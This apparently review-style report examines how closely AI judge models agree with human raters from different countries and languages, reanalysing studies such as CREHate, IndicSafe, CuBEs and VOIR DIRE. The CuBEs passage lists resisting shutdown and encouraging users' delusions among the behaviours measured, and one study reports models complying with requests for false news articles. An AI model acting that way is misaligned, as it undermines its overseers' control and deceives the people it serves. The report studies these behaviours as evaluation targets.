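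Some of this disagreement would have arisen without national differences, since any two panels of five people will sometimes disagree. To see how often, Lee and colleagues drew random panels from the 25 raters of each post, mixing the countries. Pairs of random panels agreed on 81% of posts on average, compared with 78.8% for pairs of national panels. Nationality therefore made only about 2 points' difference on average, but more for some pairs of countries. Singapore and South Africa agreed on 74.0% of posts, while Australia and the United Kingdom agreed on 83.7%, more than random panels did.

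The researchers then had five language models label the posts with ten versions of the prompt, and compared the results with each country's labels. Orca 2, Flan-T5 and OPT are older open models. The last column shows Krippendorff's alpha among individual raters in each country.

| Country of the labels | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Orca 2 | Flan-T5 | OPT | Alpha between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
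| United States | 80.6% | 70.6% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 69.3% | 0.46 |
| United Kingdom | 79.7% | 72.5% | 70.0% | 68.6% | 66.3% | 0.43 |
| Australia | 78.0% | 72.4% | 69.8% | 68.3% | 64.7% | 0.41 |
| South Africa | 78.0% | 69.3% | 68.8% | 68.4% | 66.9% | 0.35 |
| Singapore | 74.7% | 71.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 64.1% | 0.34 |

GPT-4 was the most accurate model for every country and had the widest gap between its best and worst countries. This gap was statistically significant only for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and OPT agreed most with the American labels, while the other three models agreed most with the British ones. Flan-T5 agreed with the American labels least of all.

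Noisier labels account for part of GPT-4's shortfall in Singapore. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of a panel of k raters from the alpha between individuals:

panel reliability = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

For panels of five, it gives 0.81 in the United States and 0.72 in Singapore. If hate and non-hate posts are about equally common, these figures and the square-root correction for noise imply that noise alone would have lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 80.6% to about 79%. Its actual accuracy was 74.7%, more than 4 points lower than noise alone would explain.

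Lee and colleagues checked for the effect of noise by keeping only the posts on which all five of a country's raters agreed. GPT-4 matched 95.3% of these labels in the United States and 87.1% in Singapore, so the gap grew from 6 points to 8. It should have narrowed if careless ratings had caused it. The check isn't perfect, because the Singaporean and American raters were unanimous on different sets of posts.

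These results are good evidence that GPT-4 was closer to the American raters than to the Singaporean ones on the same posts. The two groups may differ in more than nationality, though, because the researchers recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Singaporeans through a local platform called Tictag.

Naming a country in the question did not improve GPT-4's match with that country's labels for any of the five countries tested. Lee and colleagues asked, for example, whether a post was hate "in Singapore" instead of just whether it was hate. Adding the country changed between 6.5% and 8% of GPT-4's answers, and accuracy on the Singaporean labels fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. The model was a version from late 2023, so newer judges may respond differently.

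### Stricter raters in Nigeria and India

Ajayi and colleagues report a similar lean towards Western labels for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, but differences in strictness can explain most of it. They used the DiaSafety test set, which has 1,095 short exchanges in English, each a user's message and a chatbot's reply. Three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India labeled every exchange as safe or unsafe and gave a reason. The researchers treated the original labels as Western raters' labels.

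The volunteers were much stricter than the original dataset. The researchers counted an exchange as unsafe if at least three of the six volunteers called it unsafe, and 959 exchanges (88%) met that standard. The original dataset marked only 501 (46%) as unsafe. The published totals imply that the volunteers agreed with 484 of those 501 labels and marked another 475 exchanges as unsafe. Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about how bad a reply has to be to count as unsafe.

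The volunteers marked 81% of exchanges as unsafe in the category covering advice that only a professional should give, compared with 36% in the original. In one exchange, a user asked whether steroids were necessary for a type of pneumonia, and the chatbot replied that it wasn't sure but that the user's blood pressure would "skyrocket" without them. The volunteers tended to call such replies unsafe even when the chatbot admitted uncertainty, because the advice might be wrong.

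An automatic classifier produced the original labels in that category and in one about agreeing with toxic remarks, and people checked only a sample of 200. The labels therefore don't show that Western raters tolerate amateur medical advice. The two categories make up half the test set. American raters can also be strict about advice. In the 2024 test on DICES, most American raters objected to 27 conversations that GPT-4 had rated safe, and in 17 of these the user was asking for medical, legal, financial or personal advice.

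The sample was also small and unusual. All six volunteers were unpaid and had a bachelor's or master's degree, and four lived outside their country of birth. The instructions classed statements reserved for professionals as unsafe, so the labels may reflect a careful reading of the instructions as much as Nigerian or Indian norms.

Ajayi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same definitions as the volunteers and compared its labels with each set of volunteer labels. In the table, F1 combines recall (the share of the volunteers' labels that GPT-4o found) with precision (the share of GPT-4o's labels that matched the volunteers'), averaged over safe and unsafe. Phi is a correlation for yes/no labels. The shares for Nigeria and India are estimates from GPT-4o's published precision and recall.

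| Reference labels | Share marked unsafe | F1 with GPT-4o | Phi with GPT-4o | Kappa between the country's raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DiaSafety | 46% | 0.71 | 0.43 | |
| Nigeria | about 77% | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| India | about 83% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

By the same method, GPT-4o marked roughly 55% of exchanges as unsafe, so its agreement with each set of labels falls as the labels get stricter. Noise among the raters can't explain this order, because the Indian volunteers agreed with each other far more than the Nigerian volunteers did.

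Differences in strictness also limit how high phi can go. If GPT-4o marks 55% of exchanges as unsafe and the Indian raters mark 83%, phi can't exceed about 0.5, even if the Indian raters also flag every exchange that GPT-4o flags. GPT-4o reached about two-thirds of the maximum possible phi with both the Nigerian and the Indian labels, but only about half with the original ones. GPT-4o's ranking of exchanges by safety may therefore be as close to the volunteers' ranking as to the original raters'.

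This would be good news for developers, because it is easier to lower a judge's threshold for calling a reply unsafe than to fix a judge with the wrong priorities. But three volunteers per country are too few to settle the matter. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports that GPT-4o can agree well with raters on safety in Indian languages, with kappas of 0.65 to 0.69 in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi.

### Twelve countries, each with its own scenarios

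*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) compared recent AI judges with raters from more countries. The researchers wanted to measure how often language models show six kinds of unwanted behavior, including political bias, implicit stereotyping, resisting shutdown and encouraging a user's delusions. Because an AI judge would score the models' conversations, they first checked whether judges and people from different countries agreed on what counts as each behavior.

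They wrote 11 questions on which reasonable people might differ, such as whether helping someone with a practical task amounts to endorsing the false belief behind it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, turned the questions into short scenarios set in each of 12 countries. In one from the Philippines, the user suspects *usog*, a folk explanation for illness. The AI system rejects that explanation and names medical causes, but agrees to help the user keep a log that records a visit alongside the symptoms. Raters answered "yes", "partially" or "no" to whether the system had shown the behavior in question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also written a reason for each answer, which may have nudged raters towards the answer with the most persuasive reason.

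Sixty people, five for each of 12 countries, each rated 31 scenarios, for a total of 1,860 labels. The countries were the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Australia, India, Pakistan, the Philippines, Nigeria, Uganda and Egypt. Raters had to have a national or ethnic affiliation with their country, but did not necessarily live there. Everything was in English.

Ayad and colleagues report that the 12 countries gave the same majority answer to only one of the 11 questions and entirely opposing answers to four. The caption of their chart gives a different count, with all three answers appearing on eight questions, which would mean that each of those eight had a "yes" majority in some countries and a "no" majority in others. Raters from Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were the strictest about stereotypes. Every country was lenient about delusions.

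Opposing majorities are weaker evidence of cultural differences than they seem. A country's answer to one question is based on about 14 ratings, because five people rated two or three scenarios each. If 60% of people in every country would say "yes" and 40% "no", there is a 15% chance that most of the 14 ratings in any one country will be "no". The chance that this happens in at least one of the 12 countries is about 86%. Ratings by the same person tend to agree, which makes a "no" majority by chance even more likely.

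### Where raters agree, judges agree with them

The researchers had four candidate judge models rate the same scenarios and compared each model's ratings with the majority answers. They used a weighted kappa, which penalizes "yes" against "no" more heavily than "yes" against "partially". Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest kappa, 0.633, just ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Flash at 0.631. Gemini gave the same answer as the majority 67.7% of the time. The researchers chose it for their main experiment because it cost much less.

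All four judges agreed most with people in the countries where raters agreed most with each other, as expected given the human ceiling. Ayad and colleagues single out Nigeria as high on both kinds of agreement. The table shows the weighted kappa between two raters from the same country. The last column estimates the kappa that a perfect judge could reach with the majority of five such raters, calculated as the square root of the Spearman-Brown result.

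| Country | Kappa between two raters | Highest likely kappa for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Egypt | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Uganda | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Pakistan | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| United States | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Australia | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Philippines | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Germany | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Canada | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| United Kingdom | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| India | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| France | 0.10 | 0.60 |

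Even a perfect judge would seem to agree much less with French raters than with Nigerian ones, so a lower kappa for France is not a sign that the judge misunderstands French norms. Pay does not explain the pattern, since Canadians earned $15 an hour and Nigerians $7. Most of the Western countries are in the lower half of the table, so a simple comparison of kappas could hide any lean the judges have towards Western views.

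### Do judges flatten cultural differences?

Ayad and colleagues conclude that current judges "systematically flatten" differences between cultures, meaning that a judge defaults to one typical view and its answers vary less between countries than people's do. Their results don't establish this, because they report each judge's agreement over all countries together and don't show how its answers varied by country. The claim is still plausible, since a judge has a single set of trained tendencies, and GPT-4 hardly adapted on CREHate when researchers named a country.

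The overall figure gives a rough test of whether judges flatten differences between countries. The estimated limits in the table average 0.79, so Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.633, reached about 80% of the score possible for a perfect judge. The remaining 20% includes every kind of error, from misreading a scenario to missing a local norm. Flattening could account for some or all of it, but judges that ignored large and consistent differences between countries would probably score lower.

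Showing the judge's answers beside the human ones would not be enough either, because averages of a few raters vary by chance. Suppose "yes" counts as 1, "partially" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.4. With about 14 ratings per country and question, the national averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.11 even if views were the same everywhere. A judge that correctly gave the same average everywhere would then appear to miss national differences. Splitting each country's raters into two groups would help, because a real national difference should show up in both.

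Each country's raters also saw only scenarios set in their own country. If Pakistani raters found more stereotyping than French raters, Pakistani norms may be stricter, or Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have written more blatant stereotypes into the Pakistani scenarios. In the second case, a judge that read the scenarios correctly would also rate the two countries' scenarios differently, even if it knew nothing about Pakistani norms.

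The paper's main experiment has a similar limitation. Gemini 3 Flash scored 13 models in conversations set in the 12 countries and in conversations with no country specified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received 8.78 out of 10 for political bias when no country was specified and an average of 2.72 when one was. A gap that large is a good reason to test models in local settings. But Gemini scored both kinds of conversation, and the 60 raters labeled only the short scenarios, so the gap doesn't show that people in Egypt or Germany would have scored the conversations differently from Gemini.

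The result may also depend on the choice of judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that raw agreement among several judges was high largely because they kept choosing the same dominant label, such as "safe". Corrected for chance, their agreement was much lower, and it was particularly weak on cultural sensitivity. A judge that calls almost everything safe will show little difference between countries, however much it knows about them. A fair test would have all 60 raters and several judges label the same scenarios, and would report how often the raters and the judges used each answer.

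## Does agreement fall when the text is in another language?

An AI judge probably agrees with people less in languages that have little digital text for it to learn from, such as Odia or Yoruba, but researchers have measured the drop in only a few of them. Many papers on the question instead measure whether a judge gives the same verdict on a text and its translation. That test needs no human raters, so it can cover dozens of languages cheaply.

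A judge can be consistent across languages without agreeing with raters. One that always picks the longer response will give nearly the same verdicts in English and Korean, and may agree poorly with raters in both. Consistency is also a poor guide to where a judge goes wrong. Suppose a set of yes/no questions has the same right answers in every language, and a judge is right on 92% of them in English and 88% in Korean. Its verdicts will differ between the languages on 4% of the questions if every English mistake is also a Korean one, and on 20% if the mistakes never overlap.

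On matters of taste, perfect consistency isn't desirable, because the majorities in two countries may prefer different responses, as in the Ohio and Daegu example.

### The same answers in 25 languages

The consistency figure that later papers quote comes from *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025). Fu and Liu used five datasets that contain the same material in several languages, covering questions about a passage, maths problems, translations, summaries and dialogues. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse, a model trained especially for multilingual use. The instructions were always in English and named the language of the text. In one version the judge answered "correct" or "incorrect", and in the other it gave a grade from 1 to 5.

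Fu and Liu measured consistency across languages by treating a judge's verdicts in each language as a separate rater's and calculating Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. They report an average of about 0.3, but their published results for the separate tasks average 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge overall, with kappas for yes/no verdicts ranging from 0.17 on translations to 0.54 on summaries.

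The judges' verdicts in European languages were closest to their English verdicts. On questions about a passage, the kappa between English and Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On maths problems, one judge's kappa between English and Telugu was 0.002, no better than chance.

These kappas make the judges look worse than they were, because every answer they graded was the dataset's own reference answer. A perfect judge would label every answer "correct", and kappa is misleading when one label dominates. Fu and Liu chose this design because wrong answers that match exactly across languages are hard to obtain. Raw agreement can be calculated from the published figures. If a judge labels a fraction a of answers "correct", chance agreement is p_e = a² + (1 − a)², and raw agreement is p_e + κ(1 − p_e).

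| Judge and task | Share judged correct | Fleiss' kappa | Same verdict in two languages (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, passage questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, passage questions | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| Llama 3.3, passage questions | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

On passage questions, GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in any two languages about 96% of the time, yet its kappa was less than half of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the table for summaries, where it rejected a third of the reference texts. It tended to reject the same summaries in several languages, which raises kappa, and some of those rejections may be correct.

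Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) had the same problem in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, where four judges, including Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5, scored reference answers. Fleiss' kappa fell towards zero despite substantial raw agreement, which they attribute to the correction for chance rather than to real disagreement. As a check, they also had the judges score answers written by AI systems, and these scores were lower and more spread out. Aya Expanse's average fell from 4.35 to 3.68 out of 5, and its standard deviation doubled.

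A kappa of 0.3 on reference answers is therefore a poor guide to how consistent a judge would be on an ordinary mix of good and bad answers. Llama 3.3's result is harder to explain this way, because the model rejected a fifth of the correct answers to passage questions and its verdicts differed between two languages almost a third of the time.

### Larger models, multilingual training and translated instructions

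Fu and Liu conclude that neither a larger model nor multilingual training directly improves consistency. Their evidence on size is reasonably good because they compared versions of the same model. Qwen 2.5's consistency did not rise steadily between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the 14-billion version was more consistent on translations than the 72-billion version.

The evidence on multilingual training is weaker. Aya Expanse had an average yes/no kappa of 0.27, the same as Qwen 2.5 and well above Llama 3.3's 0.16, although both of those models are more than twice its size. But the three differ in many ways besides their multilingual training, so a fair test would train one model with and without the extra languages.

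Two cheaper remedies helped somewhat. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grade raised its kappa on passage questions from 0.25 to 0.32. A majority vote among the three open models was usually more consistent than the worst of them, which is useful to a developer who doesn't know which judge to trust. But it beat the best one on only two of the five yes/no tasks.

The effect of writing the instructions in the language of the text depends on the judge. Mehrabi and colleagues tested nine ways of prompting in 27 languages, 18 of them African languages with few digital resources. Translated instructions raised the average score given by Google's Gemma 3 by 0.83 points on the five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. For texts in Yoruba, Aya's average fell by 2.16 points. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so poor wording may account for part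 of the change.

A difference between a chatbot's average scores in French and Yoruba may therefore reflect the judge and its prompt as much as the chatbot. Prompting also affected judges differently, so a prompt validated with one judge may not suit another.

### Who checks the judge against native speakers?

Consistency tests leave out the people who will use the chatbot. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews how often researchers compare AI judges with those users. Its search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, found 33 papers that used AI judges in multilingual settings or in low-resource languages, which have little text and few labeled datasets.

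Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but not always in every language the judge was used on. One team built a judge for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese and checked it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no such comparison, including three that judged text in low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yoruba. The remaining two, one of them Fu and Liu's, tested only whether judges were consistent.

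The languages in the survey are also unevenly spread. Low-resource languages made up at least half of the total in only eight of the 33 papers, and six of those eight focused mainly on South Asia. The Sub-Saharan African languages were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba, and no paper covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language. Fifteen papers relied on a single family of judge models.

In studies that made the comparison in low-resource languages, agreement varied with the language. *PARIKSHA* (Watts and colleagues, 2024) compared human and AI ratings in ten Indian languages. According to the review, agreement was lower when raters and judges scored responses one at a time, particularly in Bengali and Odia. It was also lower for responses that involved cultural nuances. Another team tested GPT-4 in nine languages and found that it tended to give higher scores than people when the people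 disagreed among themselves, especially in lower-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet.

Overly generous scoring does more harm when a judge grades one response at a time. In a pairwise comparison, generosity towards both responses cancels out, but a single grade stays inflated, so a chatbot that writes stilted Odia may look as good as one that writes fluent English.

For African languages, Mehrabi and colleagues compared their judges' scores with human ratings of 12,565 machine translations involving 11 languages, including Amharic, Igbo and Somali. The rank correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.46, depending on the judge and the prompt. When the prompt cast the judge as a professional translator, the correlation averaged 0.40 across the four judges. Their published averages imply about 0.52 for the same kind of prompt on two English datasets, but one of those datasets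 contains summaries, so the tasks differ as well as the languages.

Even the correlation of 0.40 may overstate how well the judges agree with human raters. Each correlation pools all 11 languages, so a judge can do well by learning that translations in one language are generally worse than those in another, even if it is poor at telling a good Somali translation from a bad one. Language accounted for about a third of the variation in the judges' translation scores when the researchers included this dataset and 3% when they left it out, so differences between languages probably contributed a good deal to the correlations. Separate correlations for each language, alongside the agreement between two human raters, would show how much.

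### How a ranking can survive poor agreement

A judge that often disagrees with people about single responses can still rank chatbots in roughly the order people would, because a ranking averages over many comparisons. Suppose human raters prefer model A to model B in a share w of their comparisons, and the judge's kappa with them is κ. If the judge's mistakes favor neither model, the share of comparisons that A wins according to the judge is

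w_judge = 0.5 + κ × (w − 0.5)

A kappa of 0.3 corresponds to 65% agreement on pairs in shuffled order. If people prefer A 70% of the time, a judge with that kappa will prefer it 56% of the time, so A stays ahead by a smaller margin. The judge would have about an 11% chance of ranking B first overall with 100 comparisons, and less than a 1% chance with 400.

More comparisons can't correct a judge that leans towards one of the models. If people preferred A only 55% of the time, the same judge would prefer it 51.5% of the time, and a lean of 2 points towards B's style would put B ahead. Judges tend to overrate text they wrote themselves, a lean that is well documented. The review notes that this is a particular worry in languages that only a few models handle, because the same model may have to both write and judge the text.

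A good match between the judge's rankings and the raters' is useful to someone choosing a chatbot for users in Odisha. It is much less reassuring to someone who uses the judge's verdicts to train a model or block unsafe replies. A wrongly blocked reply affects one user, and mistakes elsewhere don't undo that.

### Safety labels in 12 South Asian languages

Safety labels depend less on taste than preference pairs do, and judges have done better on them. For *IndicSafe*, researchers at Oracle gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 languages, including Hindi, Urdu, Odia and Nepali. Many of the prompts concerned caste, religion or politics. GPT-4o labeled all 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators labeled a sample of 3,000 to check its labels.

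GPT-4o's overall kappa with the annotators was 0.64, compared with 0.67 between annotators. By the square-root rule for noisy ratings, a judge that made no mistakes of its own would reach about 0.82 with a single annotator. GPT-4o reached about four-fifths of that, similar to Claude Opus 4.5's result on the English scenarios of CuBEs.

Kappa was highest in Hindi, at 0.69, and lowest in Nepali, at 0.57, but this gap of 0.12 could be due to chance. With about 250 responses per language, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.08 in either direction. If all twelve languages had the same true kappa, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.13 between the highest and the lowest. The sample is therefore too small to show that the amount of Nepali text GPT-4o had learned from explains the lower kappa in Nepali.

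The type of prompt affected agreement at least as much as the language did. Kappa was 0.71 for requests for harmful instructions and 0.56 for deliberately tricky or ambiguous prompts. In a separate sample of 400 cases, the researchers found 33 in which GPT-4o had rated an unsafe reply safe and 15 in which it had rated a harmless reply unsafe. GPT-4o seems to have been more lenient than the reviewers. It was also more lenient than the volunteers from Nigeria and India who labeled English exchanges for Ajayi and colleagues.

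*IndicSafe* is better known for finding that all 12 translations of a prompt received the same safety label only 12.8% of the time. The models wrote a new reply in each language, and some replies really were less safe than others, so this figure does not measure the judge's consistency. But the judge's mistakes must have lowered it. A kappa of 0.64 on these four labels corresponds to about 76% raw agreement with the annotators. If GPT-4o made its 24% of mistakes at random, it would label all 12 replies to a prompt correctly only about 4% of the time, even if they were equally safe. Its mistakes probably cluster on the hardest prompts, so the real effect would be smaller, but some of the apparent difference between languages is likely noise in the labels.

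### A simpler question in eight languages

Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, asked their judges a question that left even less room for opinion, which was whether a model had written a news article based on a false claim or refused. They collected 440 requests for such articles, translated each into eight languages, and had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 respond. For each language, one of the researchers, a native speaker, answered the same question. Two people labelled an initial sample of 100 responses and agreed on 97% of them.

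As judges, GPT-4o matched these labels 90.1% of the time and Llama 3.3 matched them 89.9% of the time. These raw agreement rates are high, but the models had complied with most of the requests. Llama 3.3 wrote more than 97% of the false articles requested in Nepali, for example, so a judge that always answered "complied" without reading anything would have been right on almost all of its Nepali responses. A kappa for each language would show how far the judges' agreement with the labels exceeded chance.

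The judges' 10% error rate also looks large beside the 3% of labels on which two people disagreed. Differences in values are unlikely to explain the errors, since whether a chatbot wrote an article is a matter of fact. The judges may have misread partial refusals, or articles that debunked the claim instead of supporting it. A judge that makes such mistakes will agree less with raters in any country, including the United States, and a better model would recover the lost agreement.

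### Language or country?

Neither safety study shows whether a judge agrees less with people in a particular country. Several languages in *IndicSafe* are spoken in more than one country, including Bengali (India and Bangladesh), Tamil (India and Sri Lanka) and Urdu (Pakistan and India). The kappa of 0.67 for Bengali doesn't distinguish between a reader in Kolkata and one in Dhaka, though they might react differently to a reply about Indian politics or religion. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the French prompts included false claims from Cameroon, but one person provided all the labels on French text.

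The raters were also much more like the judge's designers than like its eventual users. The *IndicSafe* annotators were employees, and their guidelines mirrored the instructions in GPT-4o's prompt. The guidelines told them to choose "unsafe" when a reply felt 60/40 unsafe and to use Google Translate if needed. A high kappa here shows that GPT-4o and the annotators applied Oracle's definitions similarly, but it doesn't show that eventual users, such as a schoolteacher in Lahore, would judge the replies the same way.

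Shared guidelines remove some of the differences in opinion between people. This makes them useful for testing whether a judge understands a language, but it also hides differences between countries. Even a single definition narrowed the regional gaps in Davani and colleagues' offensiveness ratings, and the annotators for *IndicSafe* had four, along with examples and a senior reviewer to settle disputes.

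A judge's agreement with raters can differ by country even when the language stays the same, as GPT-4's results on CREHate's English posts showed. A judge may also misread Odia text on a subject where Indians and Americans have the same opinion. The review similarly distinguishes linguistic from cultural competence, and recommends that researchers record which population their human raters represent.

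Cameroon would be a good place to separate the effect of language from the effect of the raters' country, because both French and English are official languages there. A researcher could have people in Cameroon and France rate the same French replies. The judge's command of French would be the same for both groups, so any drop in agreement would come from the raters. Bilingual Cameroonians could then rate the same replies in French and in English, and any difference between their two sets of ratings would come from the language or the translation.

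By the earlier estimate, detecting a 5-point drop in agreement would take about 100 raters in each group. *IndicSafe* had 18 annotators for 12 languages, and Khan and colleagues had one annotator for each of eight languages.

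## Whose taste do judges follow when countries disagree?

VOIR DIRE, a benchmark of 626 pictures, has scores from raters in the United States and mainland China. Where the two groups disagreed, six recent AI judges, including three from American companies, came closer to the Chinese raters. The judges rarely gave low scores, and the Chinese raters usually scored those pictures higher than the U.S. raters did, so this probably has little to do with Chinese taste.

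### How VOIR DIRE works

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) names its benchmark after the questioning of prospective jurors for hidden bias. (This is not the team behind CREHate.) Each item is a picture with a question that raters answer on a scale from 1 to 5. The 313 American and 313 Chinese pictures form matched pairs, such as a celebratory meal in each country. They show food, clothes and people, or buildings and symbols. Google's image generator Gemini 3 Pro Image made them all with matching lighting and composition, so that each pair would differ mainly in cultural content.

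The researchers looked for questions on which people could reasonably differ. In one of their examples, Americans tend to associate convenience store food with low quality, while people in mainland China tend to associate it with fresh, dependable meals.

Five raters from each country scored every item, so this is a shared-item design. All ten knew both cultures well. They also rated each picture on a scale from Chinese to American, and both pools' ratings were firmly at the correct ends. The pools therefore recognized the same things in the pictures but disagreed about how good or appropriate the pictures were.

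Raters within each country were consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averages of five raters have reliabilities of about 0.97 and 0.93, so the two countries' averages would have correlated at about 0.95 if the two pools had held the same views. They actually correlated at −0.12. The averages differed by 1.77 points per item, and by 2.89 points on the pictures of Chinese food.

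The overall correlation is probably negative because raters in each country preferred their own country's pictures. On average, American raters scored the American pictures 2.20 points higher than the Chinese ones, while Chinese raters scored the Chinese pictures 0.85 points higher. Within groups of similar items, the correlation between the two countries' raters ranged from 0.04 to 0.39. They thus tended weakly to like the same dishes or outfits, but disagreed much more strongly about whole categories.

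### Why the judges matched the more generous raters

The judges were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout from American companies, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash from Chinese ones. Each scored every item with ten versions of the prompt. On average, a judge's score differed from the American raters' average by 1.37 points and from the Chinese raters' average by 1.03.

Lee and colleagues trace the difference to what they call a positivity floor. Depending on the judge, only 6% to 16% of scores were 1s or 2s. On the 213 items that American raters scored 2 or less on average, the judges gave a 1 or 2 only 10% to 24% of the time.

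Suppose American raters give a Chinese convenience-store meal 1.6 and Chinese raters give it 4.2. A judge that rarely scores below 3 might give it 3.8, which is 2.2 points from the American score and only 0.4 from the Chinese score. If the two scores were swapped, the same 3.8 would make the judge appear to share American taste.

The published averages imply that American raters scored the American pictures 0.9 to 1.4 points higher than Chinese raters did. The judges were slightly closer to the Americans on these pictures, with an error of 0.87 compared with 1.10 for the Chinese raters. Chinese raters scored the Chinese pictures 1.7 to 2.2 points higher than American raters did, and the judges were much closer to the Chinese raters (an error of 0.94 compared with 1.83). The judges were closer to the Chinese raters overall because the two groups disagreed more about the Chinese pictures.

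The judges did not reproduce either pool's taste. They scored the American half of the benchmark's pictures only 0.16 points higher than the Chinese half. Even the best judge reached a weighted kappa of only 0.27 with the pool it matched better.

Lee and colleagues also found that the judges' lean towards Chinese raters was slightly stronger for Chinese references that foreigners are unlikely to recognize. It should have been weaker for those if judges simply followed whichever view is best known around the world.

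### Can a prompt change whose taste a judge follows?

Eight of the ten prompts gave the judge a persona, telling it in English or Chinese to answer as a typical person from a given country would. Some gave only the nationality, and others added an age range, a language and favorite social media sites. The nationality made a difference, while the extra detail and the language of the prompt made little. The judges' error against raters from the picture's own country was 0.81 with a persona from that country and 1.09 with one from the other country. Adding a country's name to the question had not helped GPT-4 match that country's hate speech labels on CREHate.

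Even with an American persona, most judges scored Chinese pictures closer to the Chinese raters than to the American ones. On a scale where 0% is the Chinese raters' score and 100% is the Americans', the judges averaged about 32% over all ten prompts and 40% with an American persona. Only Llama 4 Scout passed the halfway point, at about 56%.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges have a second fault besides the floor, a default to one country's norms. Their evidence for it is weaker because the American persona, which should have removed the floor to isolate the second fault, didn't. On items that American raters had scored 1 or 2, even the most effective American persona raised the judges' share of 1s and 2s only to between 22% and 27%. About three-quarters of the judges' scores on those items were still too high, which may be enough to explain the remaining lean.

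Each judge's scores also correlated better with the Chinese raters' scores, and a constant offset can't cause that. But a judge that gives nearly every poor item a 3 or 4 can't distinguish bad from very bad, which would lower its correlation with the harsher raters. Asking the judge which of two pictures deserves the higher score would be a better test, because a floor on scores doesn't affect comparisons.

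For each pool, the next table shows the six judges' average error when each judge used whichever of the ten prompts suited that pool best. It also shows how far apart the two pools' averages were.

| Pictures | Error against US raters | Error against Chinese raters | Difference between the pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Chinese | 1.49 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

Lee and colleagues take the high error against American raters on Chinese pictures as a sign of the second fault. However, the two pools of raters also disagreed most on those pictures. The error of 1.49 is 69% of the difference between the pools, and the corresponding figure for the error against Chinese raters on American pictures is 72%. By that measure, the judges were about equally bad at matching each country's ratings of the other's pictures.

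### Worked examples and the developer's country

Lee and colleagues then added five example pictures to the prompt, one for each score from 1 to 5. Each came with the score that one country's raters had given it. In separate runs, the scores came from American or Chinese raters and the pictures were American or Chinese. These runs added 150,240 scores.

The examples did not lead the judges to give more low scores. On Chinese pictures, the share of 1s and 2s was between 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 12.7% without examples, while the share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. The judges' average position moved slightly closer to the Chinese raters, from 32% to between 28% and 30%, and whose scores the examples contained made almost no difference. The examples also undid about half or more of the American persona's effect.

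Five examples may be too few. A judge that sees one dish with a score of 1 can't tell whether the raters objected to the ingredients, the packaging or the place it was sold. Retraining on a country's ratings, as SCPO does with reward models, could teach a judge more about what raters there prefer, but it needs far more local ratings than a prompt can hold.

Choosing a judge developed in the raters' country helped little. On Chinese pictures, the Chinese companies' models had an average error of 0.88 against Chinese raters and 1.92 against American raters. The American companies' models were also closer to the Chinese raters, with errors of 1.00 and 1.74. Across all items, the developer's country changed the gap between the two errors by only about 0.10 points and had no significant effect on the correlations. The comparison rests on three models per country, which also differ in size and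 in whether they reason at length before answering.

### How much ten raters can show

The evidence that judges avoid low scores is strong because it doesn't depend much on who the raters were. The evidence about American and Chinese taste is much weaker. Lee and colleagues recruited all ten raters, aged 24 to 30, through university social media groups. They report a p-value of about 5 in 10 billion for the judges' overall lean, but that calculation treats the pictures as the sample, so it suggests that the same ten people would produce the same result with more pictures of this kind. Five other Americans might give different scores, particularly if they were older or had never lived among Chinese people. The raters' familiarity with both cultures probably made the two groups more alike than Americans and Chinese people generally are.

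The correlation of −0.12 also doesn't measure how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general, because the researchers discarded questions on which the countries were unlikely to differ, such as how good a cup of instant noodles looks or whether a navy suit is appropriate for a law firm. Both pools gave high scores to 227 of the remaining items and low scores to 39, and 360 fell into neither group. The same six judges would probably look pro-American on a benchmark where the disputed items pleased Americans more.

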